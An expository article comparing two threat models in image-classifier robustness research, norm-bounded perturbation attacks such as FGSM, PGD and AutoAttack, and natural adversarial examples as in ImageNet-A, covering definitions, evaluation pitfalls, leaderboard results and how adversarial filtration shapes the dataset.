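# Natural adversarial examples and norm-bounded perturbation attacks as threat models

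## The two threat models and the terms they rest on

An image classifier is a function f that maps the m pixel values of a picture to one of k fixed classes. Researchers usually train and test classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes. They report top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the classifier ranks the correct class highest. The classifier also assigns a probability to each class, and its confidence is the probability of the top-ranked class.

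Machine learning began to match human scores on several benchmarks around 2013, according to Ian Goodfellow's *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), the written version of a lecture to security researchers. Before then, mistakes were normal and few people studied them. Once classifiers became accurate, their remaining mistakes were puzzling.

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected unedited photographs of dragonflies that ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, mislabels. They suspect that such networks rely too heavily on colour and texture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, instead altered a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier from Google, labels correctly. They shifted its pixel values up or down by .007 on the network's internal scale, which corresponds to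 the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The panda looks the same to a viewer, but the network now labels it a gibbon, with high confidence according to OpenAI's introductory article *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017).

### Two definitions of "adversarial example"

Researchers apply the term "adversarial example" to both pictures, but only one of the two definitions in use covers both.

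The narrow definition comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term. They expected a good network to be stable under tiny changes, since a tiny change cannot turn one object into another. But for every network and every image they tried, they found a near-identical image that the network got wrong. They altered one set of photographs so that AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, labelled every one an ostrich. An adversarial example in this sense needs a starting point x that the classifier f labels correctly and a small perturbation δ that makes it fail. If y is the correct label and ε the largest size allowed for δ, then f(x) = y, f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

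Goodfellow, a co-author of that paper, has since argued for a broader definition. In the OpenAI article, he and five colleagues defined adversarial examples as inputs that "an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". He writes that he coined the term and so feels "somewhat within my rights to push a definition". By his account, the input need not be a slightly altered copy of anything. The standard of correctness is the truth about the image, not human perception, because people also fall for illusions and a machine could in principle do better. The attacker only has to intend a mistake. If an input counted as adversarial only once it had fooled the model, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition and nobody could measure progress against them.

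This matters for the dragonflies. Hendrycks and colleagues kept only photographs that their ResNet-50 models got wrong, so only other models' errors on the collection are informative.

The broad definition has not displaced the narrow one, so a reader cannot assume either meaning in a current paper. In the same year as the OpenAI article, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2017), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, still described an adversarial example as an input that someone has "modified very slightly". *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as the result of a small, well-crafted perturbation of a real natural example.

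An unmodified photograph can count as adversarial only under the broad definition, because the narrow one requires that the classifier get the starting image right and that someone then change it. Goodfellow's test case for the broad definition is a picture he took with his phone of an apple in a mesh bag, which a state-of-the-art vision model tagged only as "material". He counts the picture as adversarial because he went out of his way to find a context strange enough to fool the model. The case is slightly awkward because his family were not sure what the picture showed either, though they could tell it was fruit and their best guess was an apple.

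Goodfellow staged his apple, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues took existing pictures from photo-sharing and nature websites. Under the broad definition, selecting a picture can take the place of designing one. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), which Goodfellow also co-wrote, adopts this definition. It counts an input as adversarial if an adversary supplied it, even if the input itself is not special in any way. On that reading, a dragonfly photograph in a hiker's album is just a hard picture, but the same file becomes adversarial when somebody submits it because it fools the network.

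A natural adversarial example is a real, unmodified image that people classify correctly and that someone selected because a model gets it wrong. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021), a dissertation by one of Hendrycks's co-authors, also calls such images "hard-negative examples". The name resembles that of hard-negative mining, an older computer vision practice of searching the training images for those a model handles badly and giving them more weight in the next round of training. Szegedy and colleagues had already described their own method as similar in spirit to this practice. A norm-bounded perturbation attack is a computed change to a given image, where the size of the change, measured by a mathematical norm, stays below the fixed budget ε.

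### The parts of a threat model

A threat model states what the attacker wants, what they know about the system and which inputs they may submit. Gilmer and colleagues treat these as the rules of a game between an attacker and a defender.

An untargeted attacker wants any wrong label, while a targeted attacker wants a particular one. Goodfellow's example of a targeted attacker is an intruder at a secure building with face recognition, who must be mistaken for someone with access. The ostrich pictures came from a targeted attack. Hendrycks and colleagues accepted any wrong label for their dragonflies, which corresponds to an untargeted attack.

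Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker can read its weights, the numbers it learned in training, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs. In intermediate cases, the attacker may know the task but not the type of network, have a limited number of tries, or see the label without the probabilities. Goodfellow complains that authors use "black box" inconsistently and asks them to state the exact access they assume. An attacker without access to the weights can also build a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target, and craft inputs against that. This works to the extent that the inputs transfer, meaning that they also fool the target.

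Gilmer and colleagues also consider which side moves first. If the attacker does, the defender can collect the attacks and train on them, and Goodfellow judges that the defender then usually wins. The problem is hard when the defender must commit to a model before the attacker chooses a method. White-box attacks assume this order, because the weights must exist before an attacker can read them. A published collection of hard photographs reverses the order for any classifier trained later, because its makers had already chosen the images against one particular model.

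### Five action spaces

The remaining part, the action space, is the set of inputs the attacker may submit. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given image, with a change that no person can detect | The panda that GoogLeNet labels a gibbon |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given image, with any change that keeps its content | A pirate crops or re-films a pay-per-view boxing match to get it past a copyright filter |
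| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | A banned visitor walks past face-recognition cameras in disguise while guards look on |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required content or payload | A spammer composes an advertisement from scratch so that the mail filter lets it through |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief tries whatever will open the face lock of a stolen phone |

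In both kinds of perturbation attack, the attacker does not choose the starting point. A pirate streaming a boxing match has to start from that match, though the viewers are on the pirate's side and will accept a cropped picture. A spammer has no fixed starting point and can write a new message for every attempt. Gilmer and colleagues see no starting point in any useful sense for a disguised visitor either. The visitor does begin with their own face, but the defender never sees it undisguised, so nobody compares the two. Their test is whether the visible distance between an original and the submitted input matters for security. It matters most for the indistinguishable perturbation, but they could not find a real product or service that an attacker would need to attack in that way.

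Gilmer and colleagues call norm-bounded attacks the closest conceptual fit to this indistinguishable category. In the usual version, which they found in well over fifty papers on defences, the attacker receives a random image from the test data and may add any perturbation with a norm up to ε. The fit is imperfect because the norm is a poor measure of what people see. Shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel looks like a subtle change, but for most images it is a large change in any of the usual norms.

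Goodfellow thinks this criticism partly mistakes the purpose of the norm. Testing a classifier on arbitrary inputs requires the right label for each one, and asking people for labels is slow and expensive. If a new image lies close enough to one with a known label, the researcher can copy that label. The budget ε is the distance within which copying is safe, and on this view it should be as large as possible without changing the true class, whether or not a viewer notices the change. He calls the result a toy game that is useful for basic research but does not model real attacks. On this reading, a norm-bounded attack is a small, easily checked part of the content-preserving category.

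Natural adversarial examples fit two other categories. The attacker has no assigned starting point and can search through any number of photographs. The chosen picture must still show a dragonfly, which makes it a content-constrained input, and it will not arouse suspicion because it is a real photograph. Both categories also allow the attacker to stage, edit or draw scenes, so natural adversarial examples use very little of the freedom available.

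The two threat models overlap in one case. A norm limit of ε permits a perturbation of zero, so a norm-bounded attacker can submit a test image unchanged and succeed if the classifier already gets it wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly after a specified attack, therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy, the share classified correctly without one, as long as the attacker leaves already misclassified images unchanged. An attacker under the standard rules has to use the image given, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues found natural adversarial examples by searching for images that classifiers got wrong.

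### Security and reliability

Misclassification is a security problem when someone is searching for inputs that cause it, and a reliability problem otherwise. Ordinary testing assumes that training and test images come independently from the same source. Goodfellow points out that an attacker breaks both parts of this assumption, by submitting unusual inputs and by repeatedly sending one that works. A classifier that fails on one image in a thousand is quite reliable if images arrive at random, but an attacker who has found a failing image can make it fail every time.

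However, test data can mislead a model without anyone being malicious. Benchmark pictures tend to be clean and well framed, while people with phones take odd ones. Researchers call such a difference between training and test images a natural distribution shift when it comes from how people took or collected real images. A stop sign that the wind has blown over is a reliability problem for a self-driving car, but it is a security problem if a vandal knocked it down, even though the camera records the same scene.

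Natural adversarial examples can thus turn up on either side. Small computed perturbations hardly ever arise by accident. Szegedy and colleagues described them as low-probability pockets that random sampling around an image will not find efficiently. When they added so much random noise to pictures of handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, the classifier still got 51% right. It got none right when the perturbations were computed against it, though these were far smaller.

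Gilmer and his co-authors disagree about how much weight a designer should give to each kind of error. Most of them hold that an attacker can use errors on ordinary test images, so a defence that raises the ordinary error rate should be assumed to make a system less secure. Goodfellow dissents in a separate passage of the same paper, arguing that only the frequency of errors matters when nobody is attacking, but that security also depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. He considers it too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present, and too pessimistic to assume that one always is.

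Goodfellow proposes estimating the share p of inputs that will come from attackers. If all mistakes are equally bad, expected accuracy is (1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × robust accuracy. He applied this to an undefended ImageNet classifier and two defended ones. The better defence, ALP, resisted perturbations but did worse on clean images, and it had the highest expected accuracy only if at least 7.1% of inputs were adversarial. The other defence was not the best choice at any value of p. Goodfellow cautions that attackers may prefer weaker models, so p may depend on which model is chosen, and that the robust accuracies are upper bounds from one particular attack. A stronger attack on ALP would raise the 7.1% threshold.

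## Norm-bounded perturbation attacks: definition and computation

Each robust accuracy in Goodfellow's calculation depends on a norm, a budget ε and the attacker's method of searching for perturbations, so it means little on its own.

### Norms and budgets

ImageNet classifiers usually take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the image is a list of 150,528 numbers. An 8-bit file stores each number as a step from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. A perturbation δ is a list of the same length, with one change for each value, and a norm turns that list into a single number for its size. Three norms are in common use:

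- The l_∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, max |δ_i|.
- The l_2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length of the list, √(Σ δ_i²).
- The l_0 norm is the number of values that change at all, however far each one moves. (Strictly speaking it is not a norm, because doubling δ leaves it the same.)

Suppose one attacker adds 4/255 to every value of a picture and another turns twelve black pixels white. The two perturbations have almost the same l_2 length, 6.1 and 6.0. In l_∞ the first measures 0.016 and the second measures 1, the maximum. In l_0 the first is larger, with 150,528 changed values against 36. An attacker with an l_∞ budget of 4/255 could therefore make only the first change, and an attacker with an l_0 budget of 100 could make only the second. Gilmer and colleagues discuss conspicuous stickers on a stop sign, an attack they think can be called small only in l_0.

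A budget for one norm also cannot be reused for another. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined all 186 defended models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for classifiers that resist perturbations. The leaderboard uses an l_∞ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel pictures in ten classes, it has separate rankings at 8/255 in l_∞ and 0.5 in l_2. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an l_2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the l_2 budget. Accordingly, listed models average 53.4% robust accuracy in the l_∞ ranking and 76.4% in the l_2 ranking, although the two rankings contain different models.

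### The attack as an optimisation problem

The attacker looks for the perturbation that does the most damage within the budget:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the starting point, y is its correct label and L is the loss, the number that training minimises. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. The attacker uses the loss because knowing only whether the predicted label is right or wrong doesn't show which small change would help. A targeted attacker instead minimises the loss for the label they want. Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, also require x + δ to be a valid image, which rules out making a white pixel brighter.

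The formula fixes the starting point and the label, as the standard rules require, and assumes the attacker can set every pixel value separately, exactly as the classifier will read it. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign has much less control, because the camera's angle and the light will alter the resulting image.

Trying every allowed perturbation is impossible. In an 8-bit image, a budget of 4/255 allows nine settings for each value, from four steps down to four steps up. That makes about 10^143,640 candidate images, or somewhat fewer if parts of the picture are close to black or white. An efficient algorithm that always finds the best perturbation is also unlikely to exist, because the problem is NP-hard in general, as Gilmer and colleagues point out. Practical attacks therefore search for a good perturbation, with no guarantee that it is the best one.

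### Why tiny changes add up

A linear classifier shows why such a small budget is enough. It computes the score of a class by multiplying each value x_i by a weight w_i and adding up the products, so a perturbation changes the score by Σ w_i δ_i. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker moves every value by the full ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every product is then positive, and the total change is

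ε × Σ |w_i| = 4/255 × 150,528 × (mean absolute weight) ≈ 2,361 × (mean absolute weight)

No value moves by more than 1.6% of its range, but the score changes as much as if the attacker had switched 2,361 values of average weight from black to white.

Random noise of the same size has far less effect. If each value independently moves up or down by 4/255 with equal probability, most of the products cancel out. When the weights are all of similar size, the typical change is about 6.1 times the mean absolute weight, or 1/388 of the change the attacker achieves. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that heavy random noise on handwritten digits did less harm than much smaller computed changes.

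Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed this explanation in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples". They argued that deep networks, although not linear overall, behave linearly enough for the same sum to apply. The sum grows with the number of input values while ε stays fixed. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the multiplier at ε = 4/255 is only about 48.

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, attributes part of a network's vulnerability to its last layer, which computes a linear score over the features that the earlier layers extract. Wang replaced that layer in a ResNet-34 with a rule that picks the class whose typical features are nearest in l_2 distance, and trained both versions normally on CIFAR-10. Under a small l_∞ perturbation, the standard network's accuracy can collapse, while the distance-based version's accuracy stays high. However, distances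 capture less of the real difference between similar classes. Wang tested only one gradient-based attack, so the comparison supports the linear explanation but doesn't prove that the distance-based network is safe.

### The fast gradient sign method

In a linear classifier the attacker can read the best direction off the weights. In a deep network they can compute it from the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, a list of 150,528 slopes that give the rate at which the loss rises or falls as each value changes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy built the fast gradient sign method on this idea, and used it to make the panda:

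1. Run the image x through the network and compute the loss for the correct label y.
2. Compute the gradient g = ∇_x L(x, y) by backpropagation, the procedure that also drives training. Training uses it to adjust the weights, whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture.
3. Keep only the sign of each slope and multiply by the budget, so that δ = ε · sign(g).
4. Add δ to x, and cut off any value that falls below 0 or above 1.

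The attack requires one forward and one backward pass through the network. Its basic form is white-box because it uses the network's weights, but attackers also have ways to work without them.

Step 3 discards the size of each slope because, under an l_∞ bound, the attacker can move an unimportant value as far as an important one without limiting changes to the others. Under an l_2 bound, changing one value leaves less room to change the others, so the best single step is δ = ε · g / ‖g‖_2, which moves each value in proportion to its slope.

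If the loss were linear in the pixels, the method would find the best possible perturbation in one step (ignoring the clipping of pixel values to between 0 and 1). In a deep network, the slope at x reliably predicts the loss only close to x, so the loss may have levelled off or started to fall by the time every value has moved by the full ε.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each. The name comes from general optimisation, where the aim is usually to minimise a function, but an attacker uses the method to increase the model's loss.

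1. Start at x, or at a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image x_t.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
4. Project the result back into the allowed region. For an l_∞ budget, this means resetting any value that has drifted more than ε from the original to the nearest allowed value, and doing the same for values outside the range from 0 to 1.
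5. Repeat for a set number of steps, often from several random starts, and keep the most damaging result.

Steps 2 to 4 fit in one line, where Π stands for the projection:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇_x L(x_t, y)) )

For example, a pixel value might start at 100 on the 8-bit scale, with a budget of 4 and a step of 2. If its slope stays positive, the value goes to 102, then 104. A third step would take it to 106, but the projection returns it to 104. If the slope then turns negative because other parts of the image have changed, the value moves back to 102. The fast gradient sign method would have moved it to 104 and left it there. For an l_2 budget, the projection instead shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε whenever it is longer than ε.

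Each step requires another forward and backward pass, so the number of steps depends on the available compute. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), a paper on defending CLIP, uses ten steps. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) uses twenty, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a hundred.

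The same loop works with other losses. CLIP is a model that places images and texts in a shared space and classifies an image by finding the nearest description, such as "This is a photo of a dog". Nguyen and colleagues describe two ways to attack it during defensive training. One uses PGD to raise the cross-entropy loss computed from the match between the image and the class descriptions. The other moves the image as far as possible from its original position in the shared space, which doesn't require a label.

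### Robust accuracy and weak attacks

According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), Aleksander Madry and colleagues popularised the term "robust accuracy" for accuracy under a PGD attack. Papers now routinely report it next to clean accuracy.

A defender wants to know the share of test images for which no perturbation within the budget works. An attack can show that such a perturbation exists but not that none does, because a better attack might succeed where it failed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore always at least as high as the true figure, and a weak attack makes a defence look better than it is. Gilmer and colleagues call such scores potentially loose bounds "in the wrong direction". They report that by 2018, three papers had shown that a combined 18 published defences were less robust than their inventors had claimed.

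Some defences stop PGD from finding harmful perturbations that still exist, a problem called gradient masking. PGD relies on the gradient, and a network that contains rounding or another abrupt step may have a gradient that is zero or uninformative. Wang's own proposal has this problem because part of it depends on which class an ordinary classifier ranks first, and that choice changes abruptly. He warns that a naive test would create a false sense of security, so he crafts perturbations against several surrogate models, including the ordinary classifier inside his system, and runs them alongside standard attacks.

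One warning sign is hardness inversion, Gilmer and colleagues' term for a defence scoring better against a stronger attacker than a weaker one. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if white-box attacks do less damage, their search for perturbations has probably got stuck.

### AutoAttack and certified bounds

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 to make testing depend less on the tester's choices. It has no settings to tune and combines four attacks. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists them as APGD-CE, APGD-DLR, FAB and Square Attack. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. APGD-CE uses cross-entropy, and APGD-DLR uses a loss based on the gaps between class scores, which helps when a network is so confident that the cross-entropy gradient nearly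 vanishes. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. Square Attack changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help the attack. It doesn't use gradients, so masking them does not stop it. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

Some published claims of robustness failed almost completely under AutoAttack. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking from late 2020 includes a defence published at a leading conference in 2019 that had 0.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, and another from 2020 that had 0.26%. A network with no defence fell from 94.78% to 0.00%. Madry and colleagues' network, trained on PGD perturbations, kept 44.04%.

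AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. In the same ranking, the leading model's accuracy was 65.87% under the original paper's own attack and 65.88% under AutoAttack. The difference is tiny, but it shows that AutoAttack does not always find the most damaging perturbation. An attack tailored to a particular defence can reduce accuracy further. RobustBench's maintainers consider such attacks valuable but too slow and varied to standardise, so they restrict the kinds of model they accept.

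A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the classifier's label for a given image. The share of images that are classified correctly and have a certificate is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy. For a linear classifier, let w_i be the difference between the correct class's weight and a rival's weight on pixel i. If each pixel can change by at most ε, a perturbation can reduce the correct class's lead over that rival by at most ε × Σ |w_i|. The label cannot change if the lead over every rival is larger than this.

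Deep networks need other methods, such as randomised smoothing, in which the defender adds random noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the image and takes the network's most common answer. If the network assigns a noisy copy to one class with probability p > 1/2, no perturbation with an l_2 norm below σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can change that answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The defender estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

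Such guarantees are hard to get at the usual ImageNet budget of l_∞ 4/255. With σ = 0.5, which is very heavy noise on a scale from 0 to 1, and a vote of 99%, the guaranteed l_2 radius is about 1.16. Covering every perturbation within the budget would take a radius of 6.1. If the attacker may change all 150,528 values, a radius of 1.16 covers changes of only about 0.76/255 each, less than one 8-bit step. RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under attack and refers readers interested in verified robustness to separate work.

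### Current levels on ImageNet

MeanSparse Swin-L is the leading ImageNet entry on RobustBench, according to Bunzel's survey of July 2026, with 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. It starts from a network that has already gone through adversarial training, which means training on perturbations computed against the network itself, and adds a step that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. The 30 ImageNet models on the list average 73.1% clean accuracy and 46.7% robust accuracy.

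Reznik and colleagues compared four adversarially trained classifiers with human judgements, and report the classifiers' accuracy on the same 1,000 ImageNet images. ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. ViT-B/16 and Swin-L are transformers, which split the image into patches.

| Model | Clean accuracy | After 100-step PGD | After AutoAttack | Parameters (millions) |
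|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% | 196.5 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% | 197.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% | 86.6 |
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% | 44.5 |

PGD overstated robust accuracy even with 100 steps, by 1.6 points for the two largest models and by 4.3 points for ResNet-101. AutoAttack made Swin-L misclassify a little over a fifth of the images it had classified correctly, and ResNet-101 about two fifths. Swin-L's 62.3% does not show that it matches the leaderboard's top model, because a sample of 1,000 images leaves a margin of about three points either way. Evaluations usually use larger samples. *EasyRobust* (2025), a software toolkit for training and testing such models, measures clean accuracy on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and robust accuracy on 5,000 images selected by RobustBench.

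The leaderboard probably understates the best published result. Bunzel notes that the leaderboard's newest model dates from 2024. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reported that a very large transformer trained on DataComp-1B, a collection of more than a billion images, had beaten the previous l_∞ record on ImageNet under AutoAttack by 11.4%. The leaderboard's best score was just under 60% around that time, so the new model probably reached about 71%.

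Undefended models score close to zero under attack, and size or broad training does not seem to help. *Diversifying Counterattacks* tested an undefended CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web. It classified 59.72% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, but 0.00% after ten steps of PGD at 4/255. CLIP also fell to 0.00% on sets of flower and aircraft photographs. The paper's defence, which adds a second perturbation to each incoming picture to counteract the attacker's, raised the ImageNet figure to 24.64% but cut clean accuracy to 41.91%. Ten-step PGD is weak by current standards, so 24.64% is an upper bound on the accuracy the defence would keep against a stronger attack.

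## Natural adversarial examples: definition and collection

An attacker who may submit any photograph of a dragonfly has no need to compute a perturbation. They can look through existing photographs until they find one that the classifier gets wrong. In the notation of the perturbation problem, the task is:

maximise L(x, y) over all x in P_y

Here P_y is a finite pool of real photographs whose correct class is y. The norm-bounded attacker maximises the same loss, but over every image within distance ε of a given image.

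A finite pool is much easier to search. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 81,413 dragonfly photographs, few enough for an attacker to run the classifier on every one. This search needs no gradients, so gradient masking does not protect against it. It also finds every picture in the pool that the classifier gets wrong, though a larger pool might contain worse errors.

Labeling takes the most work in collecting natural adversarial examples, because there is no original image to copy the label from. Someone has to look at each photograph and confirm that it shows, for example, a dragonfly.

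### How Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A

Hendrycks and colleagues released their photographs with a 2019 preprint and published the final paper in 2021 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. They called the collection ImageNet-A and built it in six steps:

1. They chose 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so that any confusion among them would be a serious error. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle is stronger evidence of a fault than mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They left out rare classes such as snow leopard, classes that had changed a lot since 2012 such as iPod, and overlapping classes such as bee and honeycomb.
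2. They downloaded photographs for each class from iNaturalist (a website where people post and identify wildlife pictures), Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo, relying on the labels and tags that users had supplied.
3. They ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each photograph, and deleted the photograph if either network classified any crop correctly. They had fine-tuned one network on the 200 classes. The other had learned all 1,000, and they used only its scores for the 200.
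4. They deleted any photograph for which either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.
5. They kept at most 15 photographs of any one confusion, because some, such as Persian cat with lynx, were greatly over-represented.
6. They picked photographs from the remaining shortlist by hand, checking that each was valid, showed a single class and was of high quality. Graduate students did this over several months.

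The dragonflies show how much the procedure throws away.

| Stage | Dragonfly photographs left |
|---|---|
| Download from iNaturalist | 81,413 |
| After a basic filter | 8,925 |
| On the automatic shortlist | 1,452 |
| After selection by hand | 80 |

About one dragonfly photograph in a thousand reached the final set. Hendrycks and colleagues chose 80 from a shortlist of 1,452 and could have taken hundreds more, so the final number reflects how many they wanted to include. The shortlist held at most 15 photographs for each wrong label, so its dragonflies must have received at least 97 different wrong labels.

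Step 3 is stricter than ordinary testing, which usually uses one central crop. It keeps a photograph only if both networks misclassify all ten crops, so one correct prediction out of twenty is enough to remove it. Step 4 comes closest to maximising the loss. It removes every photograph with a cross-entropy loss below about 1.9, which corresponds to 15% confidence in the correct class. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted the networks to have little confidence in the correct class, as they do after an untargeted perturbation attack.

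The finished set has 7,500 photographs across 200 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people would classify about 90% of the photographs correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually score above 90% on standard ImageNet pictures of the same classes.

A companion set, ImageNet-O, contains 2,000 pictures that belong to none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They come from ImageNet-22K, a larger collection, after those classes were removed, and each was kept because a ResNet-50 gave it a confident label. These are real, unmodified images selected because a model fails on them, in this case by being confident when it should not be. They are not natural adversarial examples as defined here, because none of the available labels is right, so no person could classify them correctly either.

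### Adversarial filtration

Adversarial filtration builds a test set by discarding every candidate that a chosen model classifies correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues say they were the first to apply it to images. Two language datasets from the same period, the reading-comprehension test DROP and the sentence-completion test HellaSwag, also used it.

Hendrycks and colleagues no longer call the pictures "natural adversarial examples" in the abstract of their conference version, although they keep the term in the title. They describe filtration as a way to create datasets "with limited spurious cues". A spurious cue is a feature, such as a background, that is correlated with a class in the training data but does not define it. Suppose a network recognises dragonflies partly by the reeds they sit on. It will tend to classify pictures with reeds correctly, and the filter will delete them. A later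 model then cannot score well on the remaining dragonflies just by recognising reeds.

However, the remaining pictures still contain such cues. Filtering removes pictures whose cues help the filter model, which raises the proportion whose cues mislead it. For example, a picture of a dragonfly on a background that suggests another class is especially likely to survive, because the background pushes the model towards a wrong answer.

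Filtering also concentrates labelling mistakes. Suppose that 1% of uploads carry the wrong label and that the networks fail on 10% of the others. The networks will also be counted as failing on almost every mislabelled picture, because their predictions will rarely match the wrong label. Wrong labels then make up about 9% of the pictures left after filtering, so someone has to check those pictures by hand.

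Filtration also makes a model's accuracy on ImageNet-A a poor guide to how often the model would fail on photographs that people happen to take. The dataset was never a random sample of photographs, and the cap in step 5 deliberately reduces the number of examples of the most common confusions.

### The adversary and the filter model

Under one formal definition, a natural image can be an adversarial example even though no adversary made it. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song et al., 2018) defines an unrestricted adversarial example, without reference to an attacker, as any image x that looks realistic to people and for which o(x) ≠ f(x), where f is the classifier and o is an oracle that returns the label a person would give. By this definition, if a classifier has 76% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, about 12,000 of the 50,000 validation images are adversarial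 examples (apart from any with wrong labels), and the term means little more than "error".

The broader definition that Gilmer and colleagues adopt does require an adversary, and Hendrycks and colleagues fill that role. The dragonfly photographs are natural in that they came from iNaturalist, where people posted them without trying to fool anyone. They are adversarial because the researchers selected them "to cause a fixed model to make a mistake".

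Membership in ImageNet-A depends on both the photographs and the ResNet-50 networks used to filter them, because a photograph can only be a natural adversarial example for a particular classifier. If a later model classifies an ImageNet-A photograph correctly, the photograph stays in the dataset but is not an adversarial example for that model. Filtering with a different model would also have produced a different set of photographs.

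The filter guarantees that ResNet-50 scores 0%. In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for ten further epochs on larger images, and it still got only 3.91%. Such a network should get about 90% on ordinary pictures of these classes, so most of the errors are not specific to one set of weights. The poor scores of other networks support this. Li and colleagues also found that, in a cropped version of the dataset, networks do worse on the pictures that people find harder. The photographs are difficult in themselves, but the filter selected the ones that are hardest for networks resembling ResNet-50.

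### What Li and colleagues found in the photographs

Li and colleagues suspected that many ImageNet-A pictures are hard to classify because of what surrounds the object. When they compared stingrays and red foxes in ImageNet and ImageNet-A, they found that the ImageNet-A animals were often much smaller in the frame and had more cluttered backgrounds. Most of ImageNet's stingrays were in water, whereas some of ImageNet-A's were on a shore.

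They then ran Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of an image that contributed most to a prediction, on 100 random ImageNet-A pictures. Their network, a ResNeXt-50, got 6 of the 100 right. In about 70% of the pictures it got wrong, the highlighted regions did not overlap the object. It labelled one stingray a volcano, apparently because of the ground around the animal. Li and colleagues judged the overlap by eye, so the 70% is a rough figure.

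For a more direct test, ten volunteers drew a box around the labelled object in every ImageNet-A photograph, and the researchers cropped the pictures to the boxes. The researchers dropped 127 pictures (1.7%) that contained several of the 200 classes or in which the volunteers could not find the labelled object even when they knew what it was. One is labelled "lynx" but also shows chairs, and another is labelled "ambulance" but shows no ambulance. In a third, the objects taken for cucumber slices are eyeshades. These pictures do not meet the condition that people classify the image correctly, and filtration concentrates this kind of mistake.

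On the 7,373 cropped pictures, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0% to 25.17%. The missing background may not be the only cause. Cropping also enlarges the object, since the network resizes every input to the same dimensions. When Li and colleagues kept the objects close to their original size, accuracy reached only 16.94%, so they attribute the remaining 8 points to enlargement. Selection may also have contributed, because Hendrycks and colleagues had chosen these pictures for ResNet-50's failure on all ten crops of each, and almost any change to the pictures could correct some of those errors.

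Networks that were not used in the filtering are less affected by this second problem. Cropping raised the accuracy of ResNeXt-101 from 5.85% to 34.80%, and that of EfficientNet-B7, a larger and more accurate network, from 38.09% to 49.29%. These gains support Li and colleagues' view that backgrounds and small objects account for much of the difficulty, but both networks still misclassified more than half of the images after they had been cropped around the object.

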